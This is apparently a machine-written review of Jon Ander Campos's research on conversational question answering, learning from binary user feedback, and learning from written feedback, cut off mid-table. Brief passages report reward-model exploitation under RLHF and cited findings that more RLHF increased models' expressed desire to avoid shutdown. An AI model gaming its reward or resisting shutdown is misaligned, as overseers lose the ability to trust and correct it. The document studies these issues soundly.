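# Jon Ander Campos: research career from the University of the Basque Country to Cohere

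## Doctoral training and question-answering research in the Basque Country, 2019–2020

Jon Ander Campos researches natural language processing. Much of his work is about how question-answering systems can improve from people's reactions to their answers. The University of the Basque Country lists him, under his full surname Campos Tejedor, as a researcher from 2019 to 2023. He presented his first workshop paper, on conversational systems, in 2019. He published six more papers in 2020, one of which introduced feedback-weighted learning, a method for learning from answers marked correct or incorrect. Visits to New York University led to papers on written feedback in 2022 and 2023. He submitted his doctoral thesis in June 2023 and then joined the AI company Cohere.

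At the University of the Basque Country, Campos belonged to the Ixa group, which has built language tools, mainly for Basque, for more than thirty years. The group is part of HiTZ, the university's Basque Center for Language Technologies. Before his doctorate, he did master's studies in NLP at the same university and in artificial intelligence at KU Leuven in Belgium, according to his speaker biography on the conference-talk site Underline (*Jon Ander Campos*). The biography, which dates from the second year of his doctorate, lists Eneko Agirre and Arantxa Otegi as his advisers, while the title page of his thesis, *Leveraging Feedback in Conversational Question Answering Systems* (Campos Tejedor, 2023), lists Agirre and Gorka Azkune. His advisers probably changed during the doctorate, since Otegi co-authored most of the 2020 papers and Campos thanks all three in the thesis.

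Campos's doctorate was funded by a grant from the FPU programme, a Spanish government scheme for doctoral students who may become university teachers. His research was closely tied to the European project LIHLITH, whose full name, "Learning to Interact with Humans by Lifelong Interaction with Humans", fairly describes his aim. Early in the doctorate he spent time at CNRS, the French national research organisation, and he later did summer internships at Meta and Apple.

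### Conversational question answering

Conversational question answering is the task of answering a series of questions in which later ones depend on earlier turns. For example, someone asks a cooking site, "How can I store chopped onions in the fridge without the smell?" and is told to double-bag them. The person then asks, "Have you had good experience with using a double bag like you suggested?" The second question makes no sense without the first exchange. The system therefore receives a passage *p*, the earlier questions and answers (*q*₁, *a*₁), …, (*q*ₖ₋₁, *a*ₖ₋₁) and a new question *q*ₖ, and has to produce the answer *a*ₖ.

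In the systems Campos worked with around 2020, the answer was always a stretch of words copied from the passage, so the task came down to finding where the stretch starts and where it ends. The usual tool was BERT, a language model from Google that had learned general patterns of language by filling in masked words in a large body of text. Researchers then fine-tuned it, that is, trained it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples, here questions with marked answers. BERT turns each word (strictly, each word or piece of a word) *i* of the passage into a list of numbers *T*ᵢ. Fine-tuning adds one more list, *S*, and the probability that the answer starts at word *i* is

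P_start(*i*) = exp(*S*·*T*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*S*·*T*ⱼ)

A second list, *E*, does the same for the end of the answer, and the system returns the stretch of text whose start and end have the best combined score.

Researchers mostly grade such answers with F1, a score from 0 to 100 that measures word overlap with a reference answer. If the system's answer has *s* words, the reference has *r*, and they share *m*, then F1 is 100 × 2*m*/(*s* + *r*). In the onion dialogue, the reference answer has fourteen words. The answer "double-bag in zip-tops" shares three words with it and would score about 35, although the cook would have everything they needed. The formula is symmetric, so the fourteen-word answer graded against the three-word one would get the same score. This mattered a good deal in the COVID-19 work described below.

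The other difficulty is domain shift, a difference between the material a system was trained on and the material it is used on. A system trained on questions about Wikipedia biographies may do badly on questions about onions, and no fixed training set can cover everything users will ask. Campos's interest in feedback starts from this problem, since users are present when a system gets questions its training data doesn't cover.

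### Three forms of feedback

People can give binary, preference or language feedback on an answer such as the advice to double-bag onions. With binary feedback, the user only marks the answer correct or incorrect. With preference feedback, a person compares it with a second answer, such as the advice to keep the outside of the container clean and dry, and picks the better one. With language feedback, the person writes a comment, such as "Good, but add that the outside of the bag has to be clean."

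Comments are the most informative form of user feedback, but they also take the most effort. Campos Tejedor built the thesis on binary feedback because users usually cannot supply the right answers to their own questions, but can often tell whether an answer is good enough. Voting buttons on question-and-answer sites already collect similar feedback.

Preference feedback is the basis of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare many pairs of outputs, and developers use the comparisons to train a reward model, a model that predicts how highly people would rate an output. In the onion case it might learn to score the double-bagging advice above the advice about the container. The developers then train the language model to produce outputs that score well. For a prompt *x* and an output *y*, the quantity to maximise is

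R(*x*, *y*) = r(*x*, *y*) − β log[π(*y*|*x*) / π₀(*y*|*x*)]

Here r is the reward model's score, π(*y*|*x*) is the probability of the output under the model in training, and π₀(*y*|*x*) is its probability under a frozen copy of the model from before this training began. The second term penalizes drifting away from that copy, and β sets the penalty's weight. Without the penalty, training can push the model towards outputs that exploit the reward model's mistakes and get high scores that no person would have given. The penalty does not fix another weakness, which is that preferences come without reasons, so the reward model has to infer what people liked about the better answer.

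### DoQA

When Campos began his doctoral research, the two main English datasets for conversational question answering were CoQA and QuAC. Questioners in CoQA could see the passage, which led them to ask about small details in it. Those in QuAC saw only the title and opening of a Wikipedia article about a person and had to think of things to ask. Neither group had a real need for the information. *DoQA* (Campos, Otegi and colleagues, 2020) instead started from questions that people had posted on three Stack Exchange sites, about cooking, travel and films.

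The team hired pairs of workers on Amazon's crowdsourcing platform. The "user" saw a posted question with a short introduction to its topic, and had to ask that question first and then follow up freely. The "expert" saw the site's long reply and answered by selecting a short part of it, which they could lightly reword. The expert could also say that the reply held no answer, and signal whether a line of questioning was worth pursuing. In this setup, known as the Wizard of Oz method, a person plays the part of the machine. A dialogue stopped after eight exchanges, three unanswerable questions or ten minutes. Because "I don't know" is the easiest response to give, the team paid a bonus only for questions that got a real answer. Even so, about 27% of the questions in the dataset have no answer.

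DoQA contains 2,437 dialogues with 10,917 question-answer pairs. It is much smaller than QuAC, which has 98,407 questions, but its conversations seem to be better. In a blind comparison of 50 dialogues from each dataset, the DoQA dialogue seemed more natural 84% of the time. The team also checked 50 cooking questions by hand and found that 66% needed more than a simple fact as an answer, compared with 36% in QuAC. These differences are large, although the samples are small.

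The team then tested two versions of BERT, one that took only the current question and one that also marked which words of the passage had already served as answers earlier in the dialogue. In the transfer setting, they trained each version on QuAC and about a thousand of the cooking dialogues. On new cooking dialogues, leaving out questions on which human answerers disagreed too much, the version without history scored an F1 of 43.3 and the version with history 53.2. The gap of about ten points is good evidence that the questions build on earlier turns in the conversation. On the full set of questions, the two versions scored 42.4 and 51.4, and people scored 86.6, about 35 points above the better version.

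The team held back all training dialogues on travel and films, so these two subjects directly test domain shift. The version with history scored 50.8 on travel and 51.6 on films, barely below its result on cooking. So a company with question-and-answer pages on many subjects might need to collect training dialogues for only one of them. The source of the text seems to matter more than its subject. Training on a random sample of QuAC the size of DoQA gave 36.5 on cooking, while training on the same number of cooking dialogues gave 47.8. Campos and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that people who write replies on such sites share habits of phrasing across subjects, such as addressing the reader as "you", which Wikipedia's writers never do.

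In his thesis, Campos concludes that DoQA is more challenging than QuAC because the same system scores 62.4 on QuAC, nine points higher than on DoQA. According to a footnote in the 2020 paper, however, QuAC has more reference answers per question, and a system gets credit for the closest one. With a single reference answer per question, the scores were 45.9 on QuAC and 47.8 on DoQA's cooking dialogues, which does not indicate that DoQA is harder.

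A deployed system would have to find the right passage itself, so the team also tested the system with a search of the site's posts. When it searched for similar questions and used the reply to the best match, the F1 score of the version without dialogue history fell only slightly, from 43.3 to 42.2. The test favored the system because each dialogue opened with the posted question, often word for word, and the search ranked the right post first 94% of the time. Searching the replies directly ranked the right one first only 54% of the time, and F1 fell to 37.2.

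### Work on Basque

Two papers from 2020 address the shortage of dialogue data in Basque, which had almost nothing comparable to the thousands of paid dialogues that can be collected in English.

The multilingual version of BERT covers 104 languages, and Basque gets a small share of its vocabulary. The model splits Basque words into fragments, so *etxerantz* ("towards the house") becomes four pieces with little meaning of their own. In *Give your Text Representation Models some Love*, Agerri, San Vicente and colleagues (2020), including Campos, collected 224.6 million words and word pieces of Basque, mostly news, and trained a Basque-only BERT called BERTeus. On sorting news headlines into twelve topics, BERTeus had an F1 score, based here on correct labels, of 76.8, compared with 68.4 for multilingual BERT. BERTeus had both more Basque text and its own vocabulary, so this comparison cannot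 separate their effects. But the team also trained a much simpler model, which gives each word a single fixed representation, on the same news text. It scored 69.5, slightly higher than multilingual BERT, which suggests that the text accounted for much of BERTeus's advantage.

In *Conversational Question Answering in Low Resource Scenarios*, Otegi, Agirre and colleagues (2020) created a Basque counterpart to the English dataset QuAC. Crowdsourcing platforms had too few Basque speakers, so the team recruited volunteers through social media and collected 377 dialogues with 1,634 questions. They got their best results by training on QuAC and the Basque dialogues together, with scores comparable to those for English. However, the methods for using dialogue history, which added ten points in DoQA, did not transfer directly from English to Basque.

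### Whose judgement counts

All of these results are based on automatic scores. Two further papers from 2020 deal with people's judgments of a system's output, and in the second, those judgments differ from the automatic scores.

Open-ended chatbots have no reference answers, so researchers usually had people chat with each bot and rate it, which is slow. In *Spot The Bot* (2020), a LIHLITH paper with Campos as one of nine authors, Deriu, Tuggener and colleagues had the bots talk to each other instead. They mixed these conversations with human ones and asked crowdworkers to label each speaker as human, bot or unsure. Different workers saw the first two, three or five exchanges (fewer where conversations were short), so the team could estimate how long each bot lasts before people spot it. The method is faster, but by less than the paper states. Labelling for five bots takes about 160 minutes,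 against a stated 20,000 for the older approach, but the paper's own inputs for that approach, 100 chats per bot at four minutes each, total 2,000 minutes. The Ixa group's publication list, *Argitalpenak*, records an honourable mention for the paper at EMNLP, a leading NLP conference.

The COVID-19 study began as a competition entry. In 2020 the White House and several research groups released a large collection of papers on coronaviruses, and the data-science site Kaggle ran a challenge for tools to help medical researchers find answers in it. More than 500 teams entered the first round. *Automatic Evaluation vs. User Preference in Neural Textual Question Answering* (Otegi, Campos and colleagues, 2020) describes a system that won one of the tasks, as judged by an expert committee.

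The system used a search engine to pick the 20 paragraphs most relevant to a question, then used a version of BERT trained on scientific text to look for an answer in each. If it found none in more than 85% of the paragraphs, it gave no answer, to spare researchers more unhelpful reading. Otherwise it showed the best answers highlighted in their paragraphs, with links to the papers.

The team could fine-tune the answering model on SQuAD 2.0 alone, a standard set of separate questions with mostly short answers, or on SQuAD followed by QuAC, which has longer, conversational answers. No suitable test set existed yet, so they read through outputs, preferred the longer answers and entered the version with QuAC. After the competition, a test set of 2,019 questions and answers by biomedical experts became available, and the version with SQuAD alone scored higher on it. That version had an F1 of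 51.0 and matched the reference answer exactly 28.7% of the time, compared with 40.9 and 7.5% for the version with QuAC.

Two annotators each compared the two versions on 50 questions. They saw the reference answer and both systems' answers, and chose the more suitable one or neither. On average, they preferred the version with QuAC 18.5 times and the version without it once. The remaining 30 or so were ties. The annotators agreed with each other 86% of the time.

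The difference is mostly due to answer length. The experts who wrote the test set had marked short, factual answers, and the SQuAD version gave answers of about that length. The QuAC version tended to return longer passages that included an explanation. Extra words lower the F1 score, and exact match is stricter, because a single extra word makes the answer wrong. Otegi and colleagues suspect that readers found the longer answers easier to trust, since a bare fact gives them nothing to check it against.

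The test was small and in-house, and a doctor searching the literature would not have the reference answer for comparison. The competition win does not settle which version was better either, because the committee also judged documentation and presentation and never compared the two. Still, the 18.5 to 1 result is hard to attribute to chance, and a team relying on F1 would have entered the version its own annotators almost never preferred.

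## Learning from correct and incorrect marks, 2020–2023

The central problem of Campos's thesis is how much a system can learn from users marking its answers correct or incorrect, since users can often reject an answer without knowing the right one. An answer marked correct is as useful as a label, but a mark of "incorrect" rules out only one candidate, and a passage of a few hundred words has hundreds of places where the answer could start. Training only on accepted answers doesn't solve the problem, because most of the training would then be on questions the system already answers well.

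In *Improving Conversational Question Answering Systems after Deployment using Feedback-Weighted Learning*, Campos, Cho and colleagues (2020) proposed feedback-weighted learning (FWL), a method for learning from both correct and incorrect marks. They presented the paper in December 2020 at COLING, a computational linguistics conference, where it won an Outstanding Paper award. The award placed it in the top 2% according to HiTZ's *Awards* page, but in the top 1% according to Ixa's publication list.

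### How FWL works

FWL updates a classifier, a model that chooses one of a fixed set of candidates. The question-answering systems described above have two, for the start and the end of the answer, and FWL updates them separately. For an input *x*, here a question with its passage, a classifier with parameters θ gives each candidate *y* a probability *q*(*y*|*x*; θ). The derivation starts from the probabilities the classifier ought to give:

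*p*\*(*y*|*x*) ∝ exp(β) if *y* is correct, exp(−β) if *y* is incorrect

The sign ∝ means "proportional to", and β controls how far correct answers stand above incorrect ones. Training should bring *q* close to *p*\*. A standard measure of the gap is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ_y *p*\* log(*p*\*/*q*). Because *p*\* does not depend on θ, making this gap as small as possible amounts to minimising

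L(θ) = −Σ_y *p*\*(*y*|*x*) log *q*(*y*|*x*; θ)

The sum covers every candidate, so computing it exactly would take a mark for each one. FWL estimates it from *K* answers, *y*₁ to *y*_K, which the system draws at random from

*q̂*(*y*|*x*) = λ*q*(*y*|*x*; θ) + (1 − λ)U(*y*)

Here U gives every candidate the same probability, and λ is a number between 0 and 1. Campos and colleagues used λ = 0.97, so the system picks answers using its own probabilities 97% of the time and uniformly at random the other 3%. The random picks give unlikely answers a chance to be marked.

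Likely answers still turn up more often in the sample, which would distort the estimate. The correction, known as importance sampling, is to divide each answer's target probability by its probability of being in the sample. The marks reveal the target probability only up to a constant, so the weight of answer *k* is

ω_k = exp(±β) / *q̂*(*y*_k|*x*), or equivalently log ω_k = ±β − log *q̂*(*y*_k|*x*)

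with a plus for a correct answer and a minus for an incorrect one. Dividing each weight by the total makes the unknown constant cancel, and the loss becomes

L(θ) ≈ −Σ_k *w*_k log *q*(*y*_k|*x*; θ), where *w*_k = ω_k / Σ_j ω_j

(The published formula also divides by *K*, which only rescales the loss.)

Suppose the system samples three answers with *q̂* of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, only the second is correct, and β = 1. The raw weights are exp(−1)/0.6 ≈ 0.61, exp(1)/0.3 ≈ 9.06 and exp(−1)/0.1 ≈ 3.68. After normalisation they are about 0.05, 0.68 and 0.28. A training step moves the classifier's probabilities towards these weights, so the probability of the correct answer rises and that of the first answer falls. But the probability of the third answer, which is also wrong, rises too, because its weight of 0.28 is well above its probability of 0.1.

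A larger β fixes this. A correct answer gets exp(2β) times the weight of an equally likely wrong one. That factor is about 7 when β = 1 and about 10⁶⁶ when β = 76, the value Campos and colleagues used, which gives the correct answer practically all the weight. In this example β = 5 would already give it more than 99.9%, so the exact value should matter little. This matches their tests, in which every β above 1 did about equally well when λ was above 0.8.

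If all three answers are wrong, exp(−β) appears in every weight and cancels, so the normalised weights are 0.11, 0.22 and 0.67. This lowers the probability of the answer the system rated most likely, but it raises that of the least likely wrong answer and slightly lowers that of every candidate outside the sample, including the right one. With a single sampled answer, normalisation makes its weight 1 whether the user accepts or rejects it, so the mark has no effect. FWL can therefore learn only by comparing several answers to the same question, which is a serious restriction for a system that real people use.

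### Results with error-free marks

Campos and colleagues tested FWL on simulated users. A fixed collection of real feedback would not have helped much, because marks on one system's answers may be of little use for another system that makes different mistakes. The team used datasets with known answers, training an initial system on 10% of the training data and using the other 90% to imitate the period after release. The simulated user marked an answer correct if it matched the dataset's answer exactly, and incorrect otherwise.

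They developed the method on a task that needed less computation, sorting Wikipedia articles into 219 categories with a small neural network. They chose λ and β by automated search on this task and used the same values for question answering with BERT. The system drew three categories per article and 50 answers per question, since questions have more candidates. The table compares the F1 scores of the initial system, the same system after FWL, and the same system after further training on the true answers.

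| Test | Initial system | With FWL | With true answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document classification | 86.5 | 91.6 | 91.9 |
| QuAC, no dialogue history | 46.8 | 49.3 | 53.7 |
| QuAC, with history | 49.0 | 53.1 | 55.1 |
| DoQA, cooking | 39.8 | 49.7 | 50.6 |
| DoQA, films | 40.9 | 47.3 | 46.8 |
| DoQA, travel | 35.6 | 47.2 | 47.1 |

On document classification, FWL gained about five points, nearly as much as training on true labels. (Both the 2020 paper and the table in the thesis support this figure, although the thesis text gives "more than 8 points".) On QuAC, which was harder, FWL achieved two thirds of the improvement that true answers brought when dialogue history was included, and a little over a third without it.

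The DoQA rows show results under domain shift, since the initial system was trained only on QuAC's Wikipedia dialogues. Using only the marks, FWL improved the system almost as much as training on the correct answers did. It achieved about nine tenths of that improvement on cooking and all of it on films and travel, where its lead of half a point or less is too small to be meaningful. DoQA's training dialogues are all about cooking, so the marks presumably came from cooking questions even when the test was on films or travel. That would fit the earlier finding that the source of a text matters more than its subject.

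These results required many marks. On QuAC, the system went through the questions three times and drew 50 new answers each time, for 150 marks per question. Document classification also took 150 marks per article, in 50 rounds of three. With only 219 categories, the system could instead have tried each one until the user accepted it. Campos and colleagues respond that users would soon abandon a system that kept showing them absurd answers, whereas FWL mostly shows probable ones. They also point out that a single round, with three marks per article, improved on the initial system, although the best results needed all 50 rounds.

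The reply doesn't help much with conversations, because a real system would need many users to ask the same question to collect 50 marks on it, and in a dialogue the same words can mean something else after a different exchange. Campos and colleagues acknowledge that needing repeated questions limits the method. They also assumed that every mark was right and that enough users would leave one. Campos later examined the first assumption.

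### What happens when users make mistakes

For the sixth chapter of his thesis, Campos first measured how often people mark answers wrongly. Annotators saw the background to a dialogue, the conversation so far, and the system's latest answer, and marked the answer correct or incorrect. They did not see the passage the answer came from, because an ordinary user wouldn't see it. They agreed with each other 80% of the time. Another annotator, who did have the passage, then selected the right answer afresh. Campos counted a system's answer as truly correct if its F1 score against this selection was above 0.8 and truly incorrect if it was below 0.2. These two groups covered 93% of cases. By that standard, the first annotators rejected 21% of the correct answers and accepted 25% of the incorrect ones.

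He then made the simulated user make random errors at these rates, and FWL performed far worse. On document classification, its F1 fell from 86.5 to 1.65.

The weights show how this can happen. If a user also accepts the third answer in the example above, and β is large, the second and third answers share all the weight in proportion to 1/0.3 and 1/0.1, so the right answer gets a quarter and the wrong one three quarters. Dividing by *q̂* is meant to correct the sampling, but it favours whichever accepted answer the system thought least likely, which will often be a mistake. Users who err at this rate would accept about 54 of the 218 wrong categories for an article. Campos also describes a vicious circle in which a worse system samples worse answers, the marks on them are less useful, and the system does not recover.

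His remedy was to trust marks more when users agree. The new weight is

log ω_k = β*f*_k + γH(*y*_k) − log *q*(*y*_k|*x*)

where *f*_k is 1 for "correct" and −1 for "incorrect", H(*y*_k) measures agreement among all the marks on that answer, and γ sets how much agreement counts. If *N* users have marked the answer and *N*_f of them gave mark *f*, then

H(*y*) = Σ_f [(*N*_f + 1)/(*N* + 2)] log[(*N*_f + 1)/(*N* + 2)]

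This is the negative of entropy, a measure of how mixed a set is. It is about −0.69 when the marks split evenly and approaches zero as they become unanimous. A search gave γ = 256, which makes the method strongly favor answers whose marks agree. An answer with ten matching marks gets about 10³⁰ times the weight of one with an eight-to-two split, other things being equal.

The new version of FWL raised F1 on document classification from 86.5 to 90.2, not far below the 91.6 that FWL reached with perfect marks. On QuAC with dialogue history, the score fell from 49.0 to 3.9 with the new version and to 2.8 with ordinary FWL.

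Campos attributes the failure mainly to the weaker initial system, which is more easily damaged by noise. He also attributes it to the simulation, which distributes errors at random, whereas real users would make more of them on hard questions. The formula also has a weakness that he does not discuss. H measures how much the users' marks agree, but not whether the majority accepted or rejected the answer. If nine users reject a wrong answer and one accepts it, agreement is high, so the one mistaken mark gets extra weight along with the nine accurate ones.

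In the thesis, the simulation's pseudocode also does not match its description. As printed, the pseudocode has users accept correct answers only 21% of the time, less often than incorrect ones. This is probably a misprint, because the new version could hardly have improved document classification with such marks.

### Other work on binary feedback

*Simulating Bandit Learning from User Feedback for Extractive Question Answering* (Gao, Choi and Artzi, 2022) used the same kind of simulated user but needed only one mark per question. The system shows its most probable answer and gets a reward of 1 if the user accepts it and −0.1 if not. Training then changes the log-probability of that answer in proportion to the reward. The reward is not normalised away, so a rejected answer becomes slightly less likely even without a second answer to compare it with.

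They started with a variant of BERT trained on as few as 64 examples from each of six datasets of separate questions. On SQuAD, feedback raised its F1 from 18.0 to 81.6. They then made 8% or 20% of the simulated users' marks wrong. Where the method worked with perfect marks, 8% noise barely changed the final score, and 20% was usually tolerable too. But learning could fail if the initial system was weak, as it did on SQuAD with 64 examples and 20% noise. This gives some independent support to Campos's explanation that noise does more harm when the starting point is poor.

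The method also failed on some datasets without added noise. On NewsQA, a set of questions about news articles, the score of the system that started from 64 examples fell from 20.6 to 1.1. Gao and colleagues suspect errors in the dataset's answers, which would have made the simulated marks wrong as well. They warn, as Campos does, that real users' errors are likely to be more systematic than random flips.

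Their proposed interface might reduce those errors by highlighting the answer within its passage, as the COVID-19 system from the Basque Country had done, so that users can check it. The error rates of 21% and 25% in Campos's study come from people who could not check the answers.

In a later study, *Continually Improving Extractive QA via Human Feedback*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2023) repeatedly retrained a system on feedback from real people looking for information, rather than on simulated feedback. Its answers improved over thousands of interactions, and the approach also showed promise for adapting to new domains. This is good evidence that feedback from real users can work, and it suggests that the collapse in Campos's experiments had more to do with FWL than with binary marks in general.

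Marks can also be useful without retraining a model. One of the methods in *Multi-Source Test-Time Adaptation as Dueling Bandits for Extractive Question Answering* (2023) uses simulated marks to choose among several trained models. It tracks each model's average reward and adds a bonus for models it has tried less often. Random errors should do less harm here because, at the rates Campos measured, a model that is right more often would still get more positive marks on average. The ranking would stay the same, although it would take more marks to establish.

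### The thesis's conclusions

In his thesis, submitted before the 2023 study with real users appeared, Campos describes the work as first steps towards using binary feedback in conversational question answering. He says FWL would need fewer samples and a way to handle noise before anyone could deploy it. He acknowledges that document classification misled him, because the task was easy and made the noise-resistant version look better than it was. He concludes that such methods need testing on data with the difficulties a real system would meet.

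Campos still thinks noisy feedback is worth pursuing, because giving it takes users almost no effort. Instructed annotators give more careful judgements, but they are expensive, and a system that learns only from them is limited to their preferences. ChatGPT, which already had over 100 million users, greatly increased the potential supply of feedback from ordinary users. He considers better ways of handling users' mistakes a crucial area for research, alongside learning from written feedback, which he had by then begun to study in New York.

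## Written feedback and the work at New York University, 2022–2023

Campos studied written feedback during visits to New York University hosted by Kyunghyun Cho, a co-author of the FWL paper. Campos writes in his thesis that he worked there with Ethan Perez, Jérémy Scheurer, Angelica Chen, Jun Shern Chan, Sam Bowman and Tomek Korbak. The first result was a workshop paper, *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (Scheurer, Campos and colleagues, 2022), which lists Campos under both New York University and the University of the Basque Country. Two larger papers followed: *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale* (Scheurer, Campos and colleagues, 2023), on summaries, and *Improving Code Generation by Training with Natural Language Feedback* (Chen, Scheurer and colleagues, 2023). The team later merged those two into a journal paper, *Learning from Natural Language Feedback*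 (Chen, Scheurer and colleagues, 2024), which credits Chen and Scheurer as equal contributors and gives Campos's email address at Cohere. None of this work is in his thesis.

### The case for written comments

Campos does, however, argue for it in his thesis. He starts from the point that training objectives only approximate what people want. A model trained on human answers learns to answer as people do, even when they are wrong, and one trained to predict internet text also learns to reproduce its falsehoods and insults. Feedback on the model's own outputs is a way to correct this.

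But preferences come without reasons, and Campos links this to goal misgeneralisation, in which a model learns a goal that fits its training but produces the wrong behaviour in new situations. *Imitation learning from Language Feedback*, the team's post on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, gives an example in which a person may have preferred an attempt because it reached the goal or because it ran to the right. If the goal was always on the right during training, both explanations fit every preference, but one sentence of written feedback would show which is correct.

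Campos also cites experiments by Perez and others in which more RLHF made models worse in some respects. For example, the models expressed stronger political views or a greater desire to avoid being shut down. These results are a reason to look for alternatives to RLHF, but the New York papers did not test whether written comments avoid these problems.

### How the method works

The team's method, imitation learning from language feedback (ILF), turns comments into training examples. Suppose someone writes on Reddit that a flatmate has stopped paying rent and asks whether to tell the landlord.

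1. A model summarises the post: "My flatmate and I are fighting about money."
2. A person comments: "Say that the flatmate has stopped paying rent and that the writer wants advice about telling the landlord."
3. A model reads the post, the summary and the comment, and writes several refinements.
4. A scoring method picks the refinement that best follows the comment.
5. The developers fine-tune the original model to produce that refinement from the post alone.

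After training, the model needs no comments. The developers can collect new ones on its improved summaries and repeat the process.

The last step weakens the argument that comments carry more information, because it trains the model on posts and good summaries without the comments. As with summaries written by people, the model must infer what makes each one good. Chen and colleagues acknowledge in the 2024 paper that this step is ordinary supervised learning and that comments simply make good refinements easier to obtain. So ILF is worthwhile only if a comment and a model together produce better or cheaper examples than a person writing them from scratch.

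The two summarisation papers pick refinements differently. In 2022, Scheurer and colleagues used a model that turns each text into a list of numbers, with similar lists for similar texts, and chose the refinement whose list was closest to the comment's. This works for a comment like the one above, which describes the ideal summary, but not for one like "too vague". The researchers wrote the comments themselves and often stated what the summary should contain.

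For the 2023 paper, Scheurer and colleagues hired annotators, whose comments varied much more. The old method's choice now beat a randomly chosen refinement only 48.3% of the time, no better than chance. The team instead asked InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had fine-tuned to follow instructions, whether the new text incorporated the comment. The score was

R = p(Yes) / [p(Yes) + p(No)]

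averaged over five wordings of the question. The refinement with the highest score beat a random one 56% of the time. Picking the longest refinement did better still, at 65%, which recalls the annotators in the COVID-19 study who preferred longer answers. The team treated length as a trick specific to summaries and kept the yes/no question.

### The Bayesian interpretation

The theory behind ILF closely resembles that of FWL, with the score R in place of a user's mark, but the samples come from a different source. If *c* is the post, *x*₀ the first summary, *f* the comment and *x*₁ a refinement, ILF draws refinements from

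*q*(*x*₁|*c*) = Σ π(*x*₀|*c*) *p*(*f*|*c*, *x*₀) π_R(*x*₁|*c*, *x*₀, *f*)

where the sum runs over all first summaries and comments, π is the original model and π_R the model that writes refinements. Importance sampling then gives each refinement the weight exp(βR)/*q*. Nobody can calculate *q*, because that would mean adding up every comment a person might write, so the team assumes that it is the same for all refinements. They also let β grow without limit, which leaves only the top-scoring refinement. As in FWL, so large a β makes differences in *q* mostly harmless.

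The 2023 paper also derives ILF as Bayesian inference, the updating of probabilities in the light of evidence. Let *I* = 1 mean that an output is good by human standards. The model's existing probabilities are the prior, and Bayes' rule gives

*p*(*x*₁|*c*, *I* = 1) ∝ π(*x*₁|*c*) *p*(*I* = 1|*c*, *x*₁)

This posterior is the model's original distribution of outputs, limited to the good ones. ILF alternates between using comments and refinements to produce examples that roughly follow the posterior and fine-tuning the model on those examples.

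RLHF has a similar interpretation. In the ideal case, maximising its reward minus the penalty for drifting gives

π(*y*|*x*) ∝ π₀(*y*|*x*) exp(r(*x*, *y*)/β)

which is again the old model's probabilities, reweighted by quality. The two methods therefore have the same kind of target and differ in their evidence and training procedure. The derivation makes ILF a principled alternative to RLHF, but which of them produces better outputs is a question for experiments.

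### Whether models can follow a comment

ILF fails if the model cannot act on a comment, so the team first tested whether models could do this on an artificial task. For example, a model might be given a sentence calling someone a jerk, a nice person and an idiot, and be told to remove only "jerk". In the 2022 version of the test, the largest GPT-3 model, with 175 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), produced exactly the right sentence 38.5% of the time. A model with about 6.7 billion parameters did so 8.7% of the time, and two smaller ones about 1%.

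Scheurer and colleagues concluded that only the largest models could use feedback, and worked with those from then on. But the test gave no credit for nearly correct sentences, so it may understate what the smaller models could do. It also tested models only without special training. In the code study described below, fine-tuning on 44 examples made a model with 6.1 billion parameters much better at using comments.

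### Summaries

The 2022 study used just 100 written comments. InstructGPT wrote the first summaries and 20 refinements of each, and the team fine-tuned GPT-3 on the chosen refinements. On 100 new Reddit posts, evaluators preferred the fine-tuned model's summaries to those written by the posters 51% of the time, counting ties as half. The rate was 44% for GPT-3 fine-tuned on InstructGPT's first summaries, 35% for InstructGPT and 19% for GPT-3 without fine-tuning.

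The evidence that 100 comments were enough to produce human-level summaries is weak. The standard error was five points, so the lead over the strongest baseline could be due to chance. The researchers themselves judged the summaries. Summaries by the people who wrote the Reddit posts are also not hard to beat. In 2023, evaluators preferred summaries by hired annotators to theirs 72% of the time.

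The 2023 study was much larger and compared the models' summaries with ones the annotators wrote. For each of 5,000 posts, an annotator compared two summaries, commented on the most important fault in a third, and wrote an ideal one. This let the team compare different kinds of training material on the same posts. On 698 test posts, ILF's summaries beat the annotators' summaries 31.3% of the time, compared with 28.9% for GPT-3 fine-tuned on annotators' summaries, 27.3% for GPT-3 fine-tuned on InstructGPT's first summaries, and 22.5% for InstructGPT.

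With only 100 comments, ILF scored 19.6%, the same as fine-tuning on the first summaries and below InstructGPT, so the 2022 result was not replicated. Scheurer and colleagues suspect this was partly because the annotators' comments were more varied.

The team also trained a reward model on the 5,000 comparisons. They had InstructGPT write 64 summaries of each post and kept the one that the reward model scored highest. In a second round of evaluation, these summaries beat the annotators' summaries 45.1% of the time, compared with 36.0% for ILF. When the team used the reward model to select from 64 summaries by the ILF model, the figure rose to 50.8%, about level with the annotators.

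Scheurer and colleagues take this as a sign that models learn different things from comments and comparisons. That is plausible, but in the same round the model trained on annotators' summaries scored 35.4%, only 0.6 points below ILF. The team did not combine that model with the reward model, and the combination might have done just as well. The small gap also weakens the paper's claim that ILF outperforms training on human summaries, although ILF was ahead at every sample size in the first round.

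The comments accounted for only part of the improvement. Evaluators preferred refinements to the first summaries 59.4% of the time when InstructGPT tried again without a comment, 63.9% when it had one, and 69.1% when the team also selected the best of five. About half of the 69.1% result's gain over an even 50% therefore came from asking for another attempt. Comments did help steer the model towards the main fault, which the selected refinements dealt with 57.4% of the time, compared with 30.8% for those written without a comment. Neither summarisation paper reports fine-tuning on refinements written without comments, which would have directly tested what comments add to training.

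Repeating the process gave mixed results. After three rounds of 100 comments each, the model did no better than one trained on 300 refinements from the first round, winning 50.9% of comparisons. Training GPT-3 afresh on the refinements from all three rounds raised this to 55.6%. The team suspects that a model fine-tuned repeatedly forgets some of what it learned earlier.

### Code

Code is easier to judge than a summary because a computer can test it. Chen and colleagues worked with CodeGen-Mono, an open model with 6.1 billion parameters, and MBPP, a benchmark of 974 simple Python tasks with three tests each. CodeGen attempted each task 30 times and never solved 321 of them. For each of these, annotators picked a faulty program that looked easy to fix, explained what was wrong and fixed it. One task was to add up the three lowest positive numbers in a list. The program added up the three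 lowest numbers whether or not they were positive, so the annotator wrote that it should ignore negatives and zero.

At first, only 2% of the repairs CodeGen made using these comments passed the tests, compared with 0.4% when the comments were meant for other programs. The team fine-tuned a copy of the model on 44 annotated examples, including the annotators' repairs, and the rate rose to 19%. Given several tries, this copy repaired programs for 78 further tasks. The team then fine-tuned the original model on those repairs and tested it on 100 separate tasks. The table shows how often a single attempt passed every test, and how often at least one of ten did.

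| Training examples | One attempt | Ten attempts |
|---|---|---|
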